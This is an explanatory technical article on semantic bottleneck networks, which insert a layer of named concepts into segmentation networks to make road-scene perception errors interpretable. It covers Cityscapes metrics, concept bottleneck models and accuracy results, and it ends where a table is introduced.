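# Semantic bottleneck networks in automotive perception

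## Road-scene perception and what a class label leaves out

A semantic bottleneck network is an image-recognition network with a narrow middle layer whose outputs stand for things people have words for, such as wheel, leg, skin or glass. The later layers receive only those outputs, so the final answer must be based on them. Losch, Fritz and Schiele proposed the design in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019) and tried it on pictures of city streets. A Bosch computer-vision laboratory in Hildesheim, Germany, supported the research.

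An engineer who has to fix a mistake made by a car's camera system needs to know why the system made it. In one example from that paper, the network classified construction beacons, the upright markers that fence off a work zone, as "person". Its confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest class probabilities, was above 90%. Neither the label nor the confidence score explains the error.

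### One class for every pixel

The network's task was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. It does not separate individuals, so two pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder form one region labeled "person".

For street scenes, Losch and colleagues used a public benchmark that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). Its makers drove through 50 cities, most of them German, with a stereo camera behind the windshield, and avoided heavy rain and snow. They outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. Each image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, according to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024), so a network assigns about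 2.1 million class labels per image. The 5,000 images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for a test whose labels the organisers withhold.

The annotators worked with 30 classes, but the benchmark leaves out the rare ones and scores 19. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* groups them as follows:

- flat ground: road, sidewalk
- humans: person, rider
- vehicles: car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle
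- construction: building, wall, fence
- objects: pole, traffic sign, traffic light
- nature: vegetation, terrain
- sky

These classes are deliberately coarse. A car's windows count as car, and so does a driver visible through them. "Traffic sign" covers both the front of a parking sign and a warning reflector post, and Losch and colleagues count the beacons under this class. Even a correct label would have grouped the beacon with parking signs. The list has no class for skin, glass, metal or legs, although a person explaining how they recognised a pedestrian at the kerb would probably mention something of that sort.

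### Two ways of counting errors

Pixel accuracy is the share of labelled pixels that received the right class. The other common score starts from intersection over union (IoU), which compares the region a network assigned to a class with the region that truly belongs to it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of pixels of the class that the network labeled correctly, FP is the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN is the number of pixels of the class that it missed. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. Cityscapes pools the counts over the whole test set and ignores pixels that annotators marked as void.

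Suppose 90 of an image's 100 pixels show road, 6 show a pedestrian and 4 show a beacon. The network labels the road and pedestrian pixels correctly but labels all four beacon pixels "person".

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90/90 = 1.00 |
| person | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| traffic sign | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0/4 = 0.00 |

Pixel accuracy is 96%. The mIoU is (1.00 + 0.60 + 0.00)/3, or about 53%, because the four misclassified pixels lower the IoU of two classes and the mean weights all classes equally, regardless of size.

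In a full-size image, a beacon 20 pixels wide and 60 high covers less than 0.06% of the picture, so a network could miss it entirely with no visible change in pixel accuracy. Cordts and colleagues ran a control that ignored the test image and predicted, at each pixel position, the class most frequent there in training. Road, a large class, still reached an IoU of 80%, while the mean over all 19 classes was about 10%. They warned that IoU also has a size bias, since one nearby bus contributes more pixels than many distant ones, and added a second version of the score that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to.

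Pixel accuracy and mIoU can move in opposite directions. Losch and colleagues took PSPNet, a well-performing segmentation network, and trained it for another 10,000 steps with no bottleneck. Pixel accuracy rose from 95.2% to 95.6%, while mIoU fell from 78.5% to 76.2%. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards correct pixels and ignores balance between classes. Comparing a network before and after such a change therefore requires both scores. Neither helps much with the beacon, though, because both count an error from a misleading colour the same as one from a blurred image.

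### Thousands of channels without names

The reason for a label lies somewhere in the computation between the camera image and the output. PSPNet passes the image through a long series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of maps called channels, and each channel holds one number for each location on a grid laid over the image. The last layer has 19 channels, one per class, and the class with the largest value at a location becomes its label. Earlier layers have many more channels, including 4,096 after the step that summarizes the scene at several scales, the pyramid in PSPNet's name.

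An engineer can print all 4,096 numbers for a location on the beacon. Together with the numbers at neighbouring locations, they fully determine what the remaining layers compute there. But they are nearly useless to a reader, because nobody assigned any of them a meaning and training adjusted them only to make the final labels correct.

Going through the channels and naming them one at a time would only partly help, because a network can spread a concept over several channels and use each channel for several concepts. This is a distributed representation. A case with two channels shows how it works. Let $s$ be the amount of skin at a location and $m$ the amount of metal, and let the network store

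$$a = \frac{s+m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s-m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Pure skin gives (0.71, 0.71) and pure metal gives (0.71, −0.71). Channel $a$ has the same value for both, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. The next layer can still recover $s$ exactly by computing $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Together the two channels keep all the information, although neither represents "skin" on its own.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to recognise places. They then applied a random rotation $Q$ to the outputs of one 256-channel layer, mixing every channel with every other. If the following layers first undo the rotation, the network computes exactly what it did before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some single channel fell by 80%. A network can therefore perform its task well without readable channels.

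The same experiment is also evidence that training lines up some channels with recognisable things, since rotating the channels would have made no difference if they had been arbitrary mixtures to begin with. Bau and colleagues point to a unit that detects bicycle wheels and another that detects table lamps. In the last convolutional layer of the place-recognition network, human raters found 194 of 256 units interpretable. An engineer who examines a network will therefore find some channels that can be fairly named and others that can't, with no guarantee that the beacon's label came mainly from the first group.

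### Explaining a finished network, or building a readable one

Most explanation methods take the trained network as it is. A saliency map, for example, is a heat map over the input image that marks the pixels that most influenced an output. A good saliency map might highlight the beacon. That would rule out some causes, such as a real pedestrian standing next to it, but it would leave open whether the trouble was the beacon's colour, its upright shape or something else about it. Such maps may also be unstable. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) cites work in which a constant shift was enough to make them uninterpretable.

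Network Dissection compares each internal channel's activations with images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and colours, and gives the channel the best-matching name. It needs no retraining and does not change the network's accuracy, which is an advantage for a network already tested and shipped. But its names are approximate. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names as descriptive for the interpretable units in that last AlexNet layer, compared with only 37% in the first layer.

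A harder problem for any method of this type is that the network may not have learned the concept an engineer wants. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on bird photographs. They trained an ordinary species classifier, then tried to predict attributes such as wing colour from linear combinations of its internal units. These predictions were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks they trained to output the same attributes in a dedicated layer.

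Losch and colleagues built the readable layer into the network. One of their networks replaces the 4,096 channels with 70, each assigned in advance to one of 11 materials or 59 object parts. The beacon error comes from a network of this kind, whose bottleneck showed an unusually strong response for "skin". This approach requires somebody to choose the concepts and find labelled images of them, and the narrow layer may discard information the task needs. Naming a channel "skin" also doesn't guarantee that it carries information about skin and nothing else.

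### From object detectors to concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues trace the idea of recognising things through named intermediate features to work from 2009 that identified faces and animals by their attributes. A year later Li, Su and colleagues, in *Object Bank*, described a picture by the responses of 200 ready-made detectors for objects such as sailboat, bear, water and sky. They ran each detector at 12 scales and kept its strongest response in each of 21 regions of the image, which gives 50,400 numbers per picture. A simple linear classifier then used these numbers to name the scene. On a collection of 67 kinds of indoor scene it was right 37.6% of the time, against 26% for the best earlier result they cite. Detectors with random weights did clearly worse in the same system, which suggests that its accuracy came from the object knowledge in the trained detectors. End-to-end networks,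 which learn everything between pixels and answer from data, soon became more accurate than such systems. Koh and colleagues say this left the impression that readable intermediate steps necessarily reduce performance.

Bucher and colleagues revived the idea in 2018 under the name "semantic bottleneck", though with a different aim. They replaced the image with text consisting of one generated caption and ten generated questions with their answers. A second network then used only this text to identify which of 80 object types were in the image. It reached a mean average precision, a standard score for this kind of task, of 56.0, against 61.1 for a classifier working on image features. With captions and answers written by people, the score rose to 72.2, so the lower result was due to the quality of the machine-written text rather than the use of text itself.

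The paper also tests whether people can use the text to catch errors, which is closer to what an engineer wants. Participants saw 1,000 images with the generated text and marked objects that the text had missed or invented. The paper reports that they found half of the failures, but this is true only of missed objects (308 of 614). They found 36% of the invented objects (213 of 588), and about four in ten of all their flags were false alarms. The text therefore helped people find errors but did not make the errors obvious. A more basic shortcoming for street scenes is that a sentence such as "a person is standing near the roadworks" does not identify the pixels it describes.

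Losch and colleagues kept the image grid. Their bottleneck is a stack of maps, like any other layer, with values at every location for concepts such as "skin", "wheel" and "glass", so an engineer can look up the values at the beacon's location.

The version that gave the wider family its usual name came in 2020. Koh and colleagues define a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as a network that computes

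$$x \to c \to y, \qquad \hat{c} = g(x), \quad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $c$ a list of $k$ concepts and $y$ the answer. The hats mark the network's own estimates. For a knee X-ray, $c$ holds 10 clinical findings such as bone spurs, and $y$ is the severity of arthritis. For a bird photograph, $c$ holds 112 attributes and $y$ is one of 200 species. One can train $f$ on the true concepts, train it on the outputs of a finished $g$, or train both together on a weighted sum of the concept error and the task error.

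A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts $y$ from the input $x$ only through the concepts $c$. Many other networks predict $c$ and $y$ separately from $x$, so changing the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ does not change the answer. In a CBM, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one entry and get a new grade. On X-rays, the jointly trained CBM had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On birds it was somewhat worse, misidentifying 19.9% of test images against 17.5%, and the two stricter training methods gave about 24%. The name was still in use in 2026, when *AnyBottle* cited a paper from that year on "fine-grained and verifiable" concept bottleneck models.

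A bottleneck inside a segmentation network follows the same scheme, $x \to C \to Y$, but $Y$ is a label for every pixel and $C$ is a grid of concept lists, with $h \times w \times k$ numbers instead of $k$. The concepts are useful in the beacon's case only because of this grid. A CBM with a single entry for "skin" would give a high value for almost any street with a pedestrian in it, which would reveal nothing about the beacon. A spatial bottleneck has separate values for "skin" on the beacon, on the pedestrian and on the wall behind them.

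The supervision also differs, because Koh and colleagues need concepts and answers marked on the same images, while Losch and colleagues took their concept labels from a separate image collection because Cityscapes has none. Correcting a spatial bottleneck means changing values across a region rather than a single entry. The layers after the bottleneck also combine values from neighbouring locations. In the network where 70 channels replace the 4,096, the classifier's input is a window of 3 by 3 locations, so each label depends on 630 numbers, and the arrangement of the concepts within the window can matter as much as their strength.

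## Building a layer of named concepts into a segmentation network

One way to give a segmentation network named channels is to train it from the start with a second loss that penalises disagreement between the narrow layer's channels and concept labels. Losch and colleagues considered this in 2019 but expected balancing the losses to take particular care. They started instead from PSPNet, which was already trained and accurate. Its layers also run in a single sequence, which makes it easy to split the network and insert the narrow layer.

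Call the layers before the cut A and the layers after it B. The construction has three steps:

1. Train A and B together on Cityscapes in the usual way.
2. Freeze A. Train a small layer that takes A's output and predicts concepts, using a separate image collection that has concept labels.
3. Insert this layer between A and B, give B a new first layer that accepts 70 channels, and train B again on Cityscapes. A and the concept layer stay frozen.

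Freezing the concept layer in the last step keeps the channels representing their named concepts. Cityscapes has no labels for skin or wheels, so if training could still change the concept layer, the channels would come to represent whatever helped most with the 19 classes. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the last step trains $f$ on the outputs of a finished $g$. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept methods, lists semantic bottlenecks among the concept bottleneck models, although they were introduced a year before that term.

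Because A is frozen, the concept layer can only pick out what A already computes, and A was not trained to recognise skin. The bird experiment of Koh and colleagues suggests that this limitation can matter a lot. Attributes read from a finished classifier were wrong about three times as often as those from a model trained to predict them.

### From features to concept maps

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, give the formulas. Let $x_p$ be the list of $N$ numbers that A outputs at location $p$. The concept layer consists of two linear maps, one for object parts and one for materials:

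$$c^{\text{parts}}_p = W_{\text{parts}}\,x_p + b_{\text{parts}}, \qquad c^{\text{mat}}_p = W_{\text{mat}}\,x_p + b_{\text{mat}}$$

$W_{\text{parts}}$ has 59 rows and $W_{\text{mat}}$ has 11, one per concept. Every location uses the same weights and ignores its neighbours, which is what a 1×1 convolution does, so the image grid survives. The layer then stacks the two results:

$$c_p = \left[\,c^{\text{parts}}_p \,;\, c^{\text{mat}}_p\,\right] \in \mathbb{R}^{70}$$

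These 70 numbers are the evidence at location $p$, and they are all that B receives from that location.

To train the weights, the layer converts the evidence into probabilities with a softmax and compares them with the label. If a pixel's labelled material is $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mat}} = -\log \frac{e^{c_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{11} e^{c_k}}$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. The loss for parts has the same form, with a sum over 59 channels. The two losses are separate because a pixel can have both a part label and a material label, such as "car door" and "metal". A single softmax over all 70 channels could not give both labels a probability near 1.

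For example, with only three materials and evidence of 2.0 for skin, 0.5 for metal and 0 for plastic, the softmax gives probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10%. If the label is "skin", the loss is 0.31. If the label is "metal", the loss is 1.81, and training changes the weights to raise the evidence for metal relative to the other two.

The softmax is applied only in this loss, and B receives the raw values. Applying a softmax to the values passed to B made the segmentation much worse. Adding 5 to the raw values of all three materials at a location would leave the percentages and the loss unchanged, so concept training determines how the materials compare there but not their common level. The later layers can still use that level.

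The complete network, with the bottleneck after stage $i$ of a host network with $L$ stages, is

$$f = f_L \circ \dots \circ \hat{f}_{i+1} \circ f_{\text{SSB}} \circ f_i \circ \dots \circ f_1$$

SSB stands for supervised semantic bottleneck, and the hat marks the stage whose first convolution now takes 70 input channels instead of $N$. An extra layer that widens the 70 channels back to $N$ would also have worked, but the 2021 paper avoids it because the layer could add representational power, and any accuracy it contributed would confound the comparison with the original network.

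In the 2019 experiments, the concept layer trained for 5,000 steps and the later layers for another 10,000, with 16 images per step. The procedure therefore takes little compute compared with training a segmentation network from scratch. Most of the effort goes into the concept labels, which people have to draw.

### Seventy concepts out of 377

Losch and colleagues took the labels from Broden+, a 2018 collection that merges several older image sets and has pixel-level labels for objects, parts and materials. The part and material labels cover 377 concepts, with 351 parts from the ADE and Pascal-Part datasets and 26 materials from OpenSurfaces. Many of them, such as the parts of furniture and animals, have little to do with streets. The researchers selected 70 of the concepts by hand.

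| Belongs to | Concepts |
|---|---|
| materials (11) | brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile, wood |
| person (14) | arm, back, ear, eye, eyebrow, foot, hair, hand, head, leg, mouth, neck, nose, torso |
| car (9) | bumper, door, headlight, mirror, roof, taillight, wheel, window, windshield |
| bus (6) | door, headlight, mirror, roof, wheel, window |
| van (6) | door, headlight, taillight, wheel, window, windshield |
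| building (5) | door, roof, shop, wall, window |
| train (5) | coach, coach roof, head, head roof, headlight |
| bicycle (4) | chain, handle, saddle, wheel |
| lamp (3) | arm, bulb, shade |
| motorcycle (3) | handle, headlight, wheel |
| truck (2) | wheel, windshield |
| road (1) | crosswalk |
| sky (1) | cloud |

Broden+ also has labels for whole objects, but the researchers left out those at the same level as the Cityscapes classes. A "person" channel in the bottleneck would have made the segmentation easier, but only by moving it to an earlier layer. An engineer examining the beacon misclassified as a person would then have found a strongly active "person" channel, which would not have explained the mistake.

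Despite the exclusion, the concept layer still does some object recognition, through channels named after parts. The table contains six different wheel concepts, and a channel that responds to bus wheels but not to car wheels has to distinguish buses from cars.

None of the 59 parts on the list belongs to a traffic sign, a traffic light, a fence or a sidewalk either, so the later layers must recognise these from materials, parts of other things and the surroundings. The beacon is a traffic sign, so it had no part channel of its own. This left the network with less information for recognising the correct class than for recognising "person", which has 14 parts, but it doesn't prove that the missing parts caused the error.

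In 2021 Losch and colleagues wrote that they saw no other concepts in the collection that the task needed. They had considered mirrors, columns, stairways and doors as objects, but most of these were already on the list as parts or came from very different scenes, such as mirrors photographed indoors. When they later labelled parts on Cityscapes images to measure the channels, they included the faces of traffic signs and the lamps of traffic lights. The earlier omission of these parts therefore seems to come more from the available labels than from a view that signs have no useful parts.

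Most Broden images do not resemble Cityscapes images, as the 2021 paper acknowledges. The concept layer therefore learns "skin" from one kind of photograph but must detect it in another, taken through a windshield and often from a distance. Step 3 does not test whether the layer can do this.

### Accuracy by position

The cut between A and B can go almost anywhere, and Losch and colleagues tried six positions. All six networks use the same 70 concepts. The scores are for the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

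| Position of the bottleneck | Channels replaced | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, original PSPNet | – | 78.5% | 95.2% |
| none, 10,000 more steps | – | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| after block 1 | 128 | 74.4% | 95.5% |
| after block 2 | 256 | 74.7% | 95.5% |
| after block 3 | 512 | 73.1% | 95.1% |
| after block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| after the pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1% | 94.3% |

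The network with a bottleneck after block 4 scores 2.3 points lower in mIoU than the original PSPNet and slightly higher in pixel accuracy. The bottleneck causes neither change, as shown by the comparison with PSPNet finetuned equally long without a bottleneck (second row).

Training with a loss summed over pixels can raise pixel accuracy while lowering mean IoU. Suppose a street scene has 800,000 road pixels, of which the network gets 790,000 right, and 10,000 pole pixels, of which it gets 6,000 right. After further training, it gets 3,000 more road pixels right but 1,000 fewer pole pixels. Pixel accuracy rises because 2,000 more pixels are correct, and the loss will usually fall. If no other pixels are wrongly labeled as road or pole, the IoU of road rises from 98.8% to 99.1%, while that of pole drops from 60% to 50%, so their mean falls from 79.4% to 74.6%.

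This explanation of the drop is probably incomplete, because the original training of PSPNet also used a per-pixel loss. Unlike the original training, the researchers' additional training used crops of 651 pixels instead of 713, because of limited hardware, and left out an auxiliary loss applied partway through the network. Either change could have hurt the small classes. The control was trained with the same changes, so it remains the right comparison whatever the cause.

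Compared with the control, mIoU does not drop when the bottleneck is placed after block 4. It drops by 1.5 to 3.1 points after the earlier blocks, 3.4 after the pyramid and 11.1 at the penultimate layer. The large drop at the penultimate layer is expected, because only the final layer follows that bottleneck and it must produce 19 classes from 70 values. When the bottleneck comes after block 4, another residual block, the pyramid and the classifier can all process its output further.

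The same fact makes the most accurate position for the bottleneck one of the hardest to interpret. Marcos et al. (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, credit the design with a negligible loss of accuracy but object that a highly non-linear decoder connects the concepts to the output, which makes their relation difficult to study. An engineer can look at the evidence after block 4 and still not know how the network used it to predict "person". Losch and colleagues seem to have recognized this problem, because they did their error analysis, including the beacon example, on the network with the bottleneck after the pyramid, where each label depends on only 3 by 3 locations. That network gives the clearest explanations in the paper, but its mIoU of 72.8% is not the highest.

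At the early positions, going from 128 channels to 70 hardly narrows the network, and 70 nearly arbitrary mixtures of the 128 might preserve most of what B needs. A good segmentation score after block 1 is therefore weak evidence that the channel called "bus mirror" responds to bus mirrors. After the pyramid, 70 channels replace 4,096, a nearly sixtyfold compression, so a loss of 3.4 points is more impressive.

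### Accuracy by number of concepts

The researchers then kept the bottleneck after the pyramid and varied the number of concepts. They again chose the concepts by hand, first dropping those they considered least important for street scenes. The set of 162 leaves out concepts such as furniture and domestic appliances, the set of 70 drops animal parts, and the smaller sets lose details such as eyebrows and license plates.

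| Concepts | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 76.4% | 95.7% | 351 parts, 26 materials |
| 162 | 76.0% | 95.7% | 144 parts, 18 materials |
| 70 | 72.8% | 94.3% | 59 parts, 11 materials |
| 36 | 65.1% | 93.3% | 30 parts, 6 materials |
| 6 | 26.0% | 82.1% | 5 parts, 1 material |

(The paper gives the pixel accuracy of the 70-concept network as 94.7% in the comparison of positions and 94.3% here, without explaining the difference. The mIoU is the same in both.)

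With the full set of concepts, the network slightly outperforms the finetuned control. Losch and colleagues conclude that performance is fairly robust to the number of concepts and collapses only at six. That is true of pixel accuracy but not of mIoU, which is already 11 points below the control at 36 concepts. Performance drops first on the smaller classes, which in traffic include people and signs.

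In the table, going from 70 to 162 concepts recovers 3.2 points, although most of the restored concepts, including the animal parts, are rare on streets. The gain probably doesn't come from recognizing things like cows. Each added concept also gives B one more linear mixture of the 4,096 channels, which B can use whatever the concept is called. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that relevant concepts beat irrelevant ones only when the set was small. Adding concepts improves accuracy, but some of the improvement may have little to do with the channels' names, and the engineer has more channels to read.

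### The 2021 repeat

Two years later the group repeated the experiment with PSPNet and added a second host network, MS-OCRNet, which combines predictions at several image scales and describes each pixel partly by the object region it belongs to. This time the group trained the host networks itself, for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). It then trained the concept layer for 5 epochs on Broden+ and the later layers for 60 epochs on Cityscapes. At 16 images per step, 60 epochs is about 11,000 steps, close to the 10,000 used in 2019.

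The labels for the positions changed between the papers. What the 2019 paper calls "block 4" is "stage 4" in 2021, and both have 1,024 channels. Block 3 and stage 3 likewise both have 512. The 2021 results report only mIoU:

| Position of the bottleneck | Channels replaced | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| after stage 3 | 512 | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| after stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
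| after stage 5 | 2,048 | – | 77.3% |
| after the pyramid | 4,096 | 74.7% | – |

In PSPNet, the bottleneck after stage 4 again lowers the score by only 0.2 points. Losch and colleagues call this full recovery, which is reasonable. However, each entry is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs, and a difference of 0.2 points could reverse in another run. The pyramid position is again worse, by 2.9 points.

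MS-OCRNet loses 1.4 to 2.3 points, and its best position is stage 3. The advantage of stage 4 is therefore specific to PSPNet as far as these results show, and building a bottleneck into another network would require trying several positions. The results in both columns are slightly uncertain because the later layers of the bottleneck networks were trained for 60 more epochs than the networks they are compared with. In 2019, extra training lowered the mIoU, so the comparison may slightly understate the bottleneck networks' performance.

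The MS-OCRNet in this experiment also scored well below its best published result of 85.1%, which was achieved by pretraining on a second street dataset, training on the validation images and generating additional labels automatically. The researchers used PSPNet's simpler recipe so that the two host networks would be comparable. It is therefore unknown whether a concept layer would lower the score more in a network trained to 85.1%.

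### Transformers and foundation models

These results come from convolutional networks. Most newer segmenters use transformers, which divide the image into patches and let the features of each patch depend on all the others. A 2023 survey, *Semantic Segmentation using Vision Transformers*, lists a mid-sized version of one such network, SegFormer, at 81.0% mIoU on Cityscapes. *A3-FPN* (2026) adds a module that combines features from several scales and reports 80.8% for SegFormer and 81.1% for Mask2Former, gains of 2.2 and 1.7 points over the same networks without it. All of these scores are below the 85.1% for MS-OCRNet. By these figures, the Cityscapes scores of everyday networks have risen by only a few points since PSPNet, despite large changes in the networks themselves.

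The larger change for concept layers is the use of foundation models, networks pretrained on very large image collections and reused for many tasks. The *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), from a competition on robust segmentation, attaches a single linear layer to the foundation model DINOv2 and finetunes the whole network. *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, freezes the pretrained network in its Cityscapes test and trains only a normalisation step and a linear classifier on top.

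A supervised bottleneck would fit naturally into such a system. If a 70-channel concept layer sat between the frozen features and the linear classifier, each class score would be a weighted sum of 70 pieces of evidence:

$$y_p = V\,(W x_p + b) + d$$

An engineer could print $V$, a table of 19 by 70 weights, and see exactly how much "skin" contributes to "person". This would meet the objection about the non-linear decoder, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the penultimate bottleneck in PSPNet has the same form and gave the worst result of the six positions, although DINOv3's features may well be richer. Second, Marcos et al. point out that a linear layer makes every concept contribute independently, so skin next to a torso and skin on a plastic post would count equally towards "person".

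As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of this on Cityscapes, or of any supervised concept layer in a transformer trained for street segmentation. Most work on related layers has been on classifying whole images. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) cites the 2019 paper and uses the same kind of layer, a 1×1 convolution with one output channel per concept, but needs no hand-drawn labels. A language model proposes the concepts. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scores how well each concept fits each location, which is marked with a red circle drawn on the image. The layer learns to reproduce these scores on a 7×7 grid of locations.

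Their version of the classifier ResNet-50 reached 76.26% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with 76.13% for the original. Its concept layer has 4,741 concepts in place of 2,048 channels, so it is less likely to lose information than the narrow layer of the 2019 design. On a transformer, the layer gave comparable or slightly lower accuracy. In one example, the network misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter, and its concept maps showed mainly sign-related concepts at the lights. Raising the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the label. The network averages its concept maps over the image before it classifies, so it outputs one label per image and can't segment a street scene.

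*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) still uses named parts, tying each attribute of a bird to one of 12 body parts. In one example, the network attends to the correct places for the back, nape and beak but predicts the wrong attributes for them with at least 97% probability. The paper attributes this error to the part of the network that predicts colour. A concept layer can therefore locate a thing correctly and get its colour wrong, which is close to what seems to have happened with the beacon.

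The nearest successor for segmentation comes partly from the same group. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, with Schiele among them, put a concept layer on a CLIP transformer. The layer is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites the features of each patch as a few active entries from a large dictionary, here about 12 out of 8,192. Each entry $k$ has a direction $d_k$, and the rewritten features are

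$$z_p = \sum_k a_{k,p}\, d_k + b$$

where $a_{k,p}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at patch $p$. To segment an image, the system compares $z_p$ with CLIP's representation $t_w$ of each class name, such as "road" or "car", and chooses the closest. Because $z_p$ is a sum, concept $k$ contributes in proportion to $a_{k,p}\,(d_k \cdot t_w)$, and these contributions can be listed for every patch. Everything the segmentation uses passes through the concepts, as in the 2019 design.

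On Cityscapes this system reaches an mIoU of 38.5%, against 39.4% for the same approach without the concept layer. Averaged over eight benchmark settings, the difference is 0.1 points. These results aren't comparable with the 77.4% of PSPNet with a bottleneck, because the system has never trained on Cityscapes labels and works from the class names alone. They show that a transformer can include a concept layer with very little loss in segmentation accuracy.

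In 2019, Losch and colleagues chose the concept names first and then trained channels to fit them. Wittenmayer and colleagues instead learned the dictionary during training and then looked up the closest word for each entry, which removes the need for labelled concepts but makes the names less certain. In their user study, raters judged more than half of about 1,000 concepts to be mostly or completely consistent, and they acknowledge that the naming could still be improved.

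Two other lines of work use Cityscapes without named concepts inside the network. *ProtoSeg* (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) bases each prediction on similar patches from the training images and reports accuracy comparable to ordinary networks. An engineer would see which training patches the beacon resembled, but would have to work out what the patches had in common. *C-DFF* (2026), which compares how driving perception behaves in simulation and on real roads, keeps the concepts outside the tested network. A separate, ready-made Mask2Former labels the image with the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the method aligns these, on a 16 by 16 grid, with the regions that were decisive for the tested system. It requires no retraining, but its concepts are the same object-level classes that the 2019 bottleneck left out.

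## Learning the concepts without concept labels

A supervised semantic bottleneck needs people to outline every concept in thousands of images. Labelling just the whole objects in the Cityscapes training images took about 4,500 hours, and outlining parts such as mirrors, legs and headlights would take longer. The 2019 design avoided this work by reusing labels from other photographs. Concept labels are scarce well beyond driving. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, say this scarcity makes concept bottleneck models hard to train and evaluate, and they generate synthetic datasets to get around it.

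Choosing the concepts carries a separate risk. The list of 70 concepts has no parts for traffic signs, and an engineer might discover such a gap only after the network has misread a sign. Losch and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that it is hard to know in advance which concepts the channels can represent well while the network still segments accurately. Their alternative, the unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB), needs no list of concepts and trains on the Cityscapes class labels alone.

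### One active channel per location

Without concept labels, training can't tie a channel to the word "skin", but it can keep the network from spreading information over many channels. A USB does this by allowing only one active channel at each location. In the earlier example with skin and metal, the next layer recovered the amount of skin by adding two channels. That no longer works if at least one of the two is zero at every location.

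The layer is again a 1×1 convolution, now followed by a softmax:

$$u_p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W x_p + b}{T}\right)$$

The symbols $x_p$, $W$ and $b$ mean the same as in the supervised layer. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the highest score. Unlike a supervised bottleneck, a USB passes the softmax values to the later layers. After training, an argmax replaces the softmax, so the channel with the highest score outputs 1 and the others output 0.

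Training with the argmax from the start would fail, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the winning channel the same and so gives no hint of which way to adjust them. Losch and colleagues therefore start at a temperature of 1 and lower it to 0.01, a procedure known as annealing. Suppose three channels have scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5 at some location:

| Channel | Score | Output at T = 1 | Output at T = 0.01 |
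|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.2 | 43.2% | 99.9999998% |
| second | 1.0 | 35.4% | 0.0000002% |
| third | 0.5 | 21.4% | practically 0 |

At T = 1, the later layers receive three sizeable numbers and can use their proportions. At T = 0.01, the numbers indicate only that the first channel had the highest score. The high temperature is still necessary early in training, because raising the first score by 0.01 changes that channel's output by about 0.0025 at T = 1 but by only about a billionth at T = 0.01, which is far too little to learn from.

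A schedule with these end points is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{end}} + (T_{\text{start}} - T_{\text{end}})\left(1 - \frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $t$ is the training step, $\tau$ the number of steps over which the temperature falls, and $\gamma = 10$. This is a correction. The formula printed in 2021 has $T_{\text{start}}$ in place of the first $T_{\text{end}}$, so its temperature would fall from 1.99 to 1 and the softmax would never come near an argmax. The paper's own text gives 1 and 0.01, and Losch, Fritz and Schiele, in *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a shorter account of the same work, give the same values. With the corrected formula, the temperature is 0.36 after a tenth of the steps, 0.07 after a quarter and 0.011 at the halfway point. The later layers then have the second half of the schedule to adapt to inputs that are nearly always on or off.

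The bottleneck and the later layers train together on Cityscapes, while the layers before the bottleneck stay frozen. This removes the separate concept-training phase but leaves the channels free to represent whatever helps with the 19 classes.

### Why a penalty was not enough

Losch and colleagues also tried a simpler way to get one active channel. They kept the temperature at 1 and added a penalty on the entropy of the channel outputs,

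$$H(u_p) = -\sum_k u_{k,p} \log u_{k,p},$$

averaged over all locations and multiplied by 0.1. Entropy is zero when one channel has everything and highest when all channels are equal. In the example, it is 1.06 at T = 1, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three channels.

To test whether information was still spread over several channels, they replaced the softmax with an argmax in the trained networks and measured the mIoU again. If the winning channel holds all the information the later layers use, the mIoU should hardly change. In the table, "4 × 50" means four bottlenecks side by side with 50 channels each. All results are for PSPNet.

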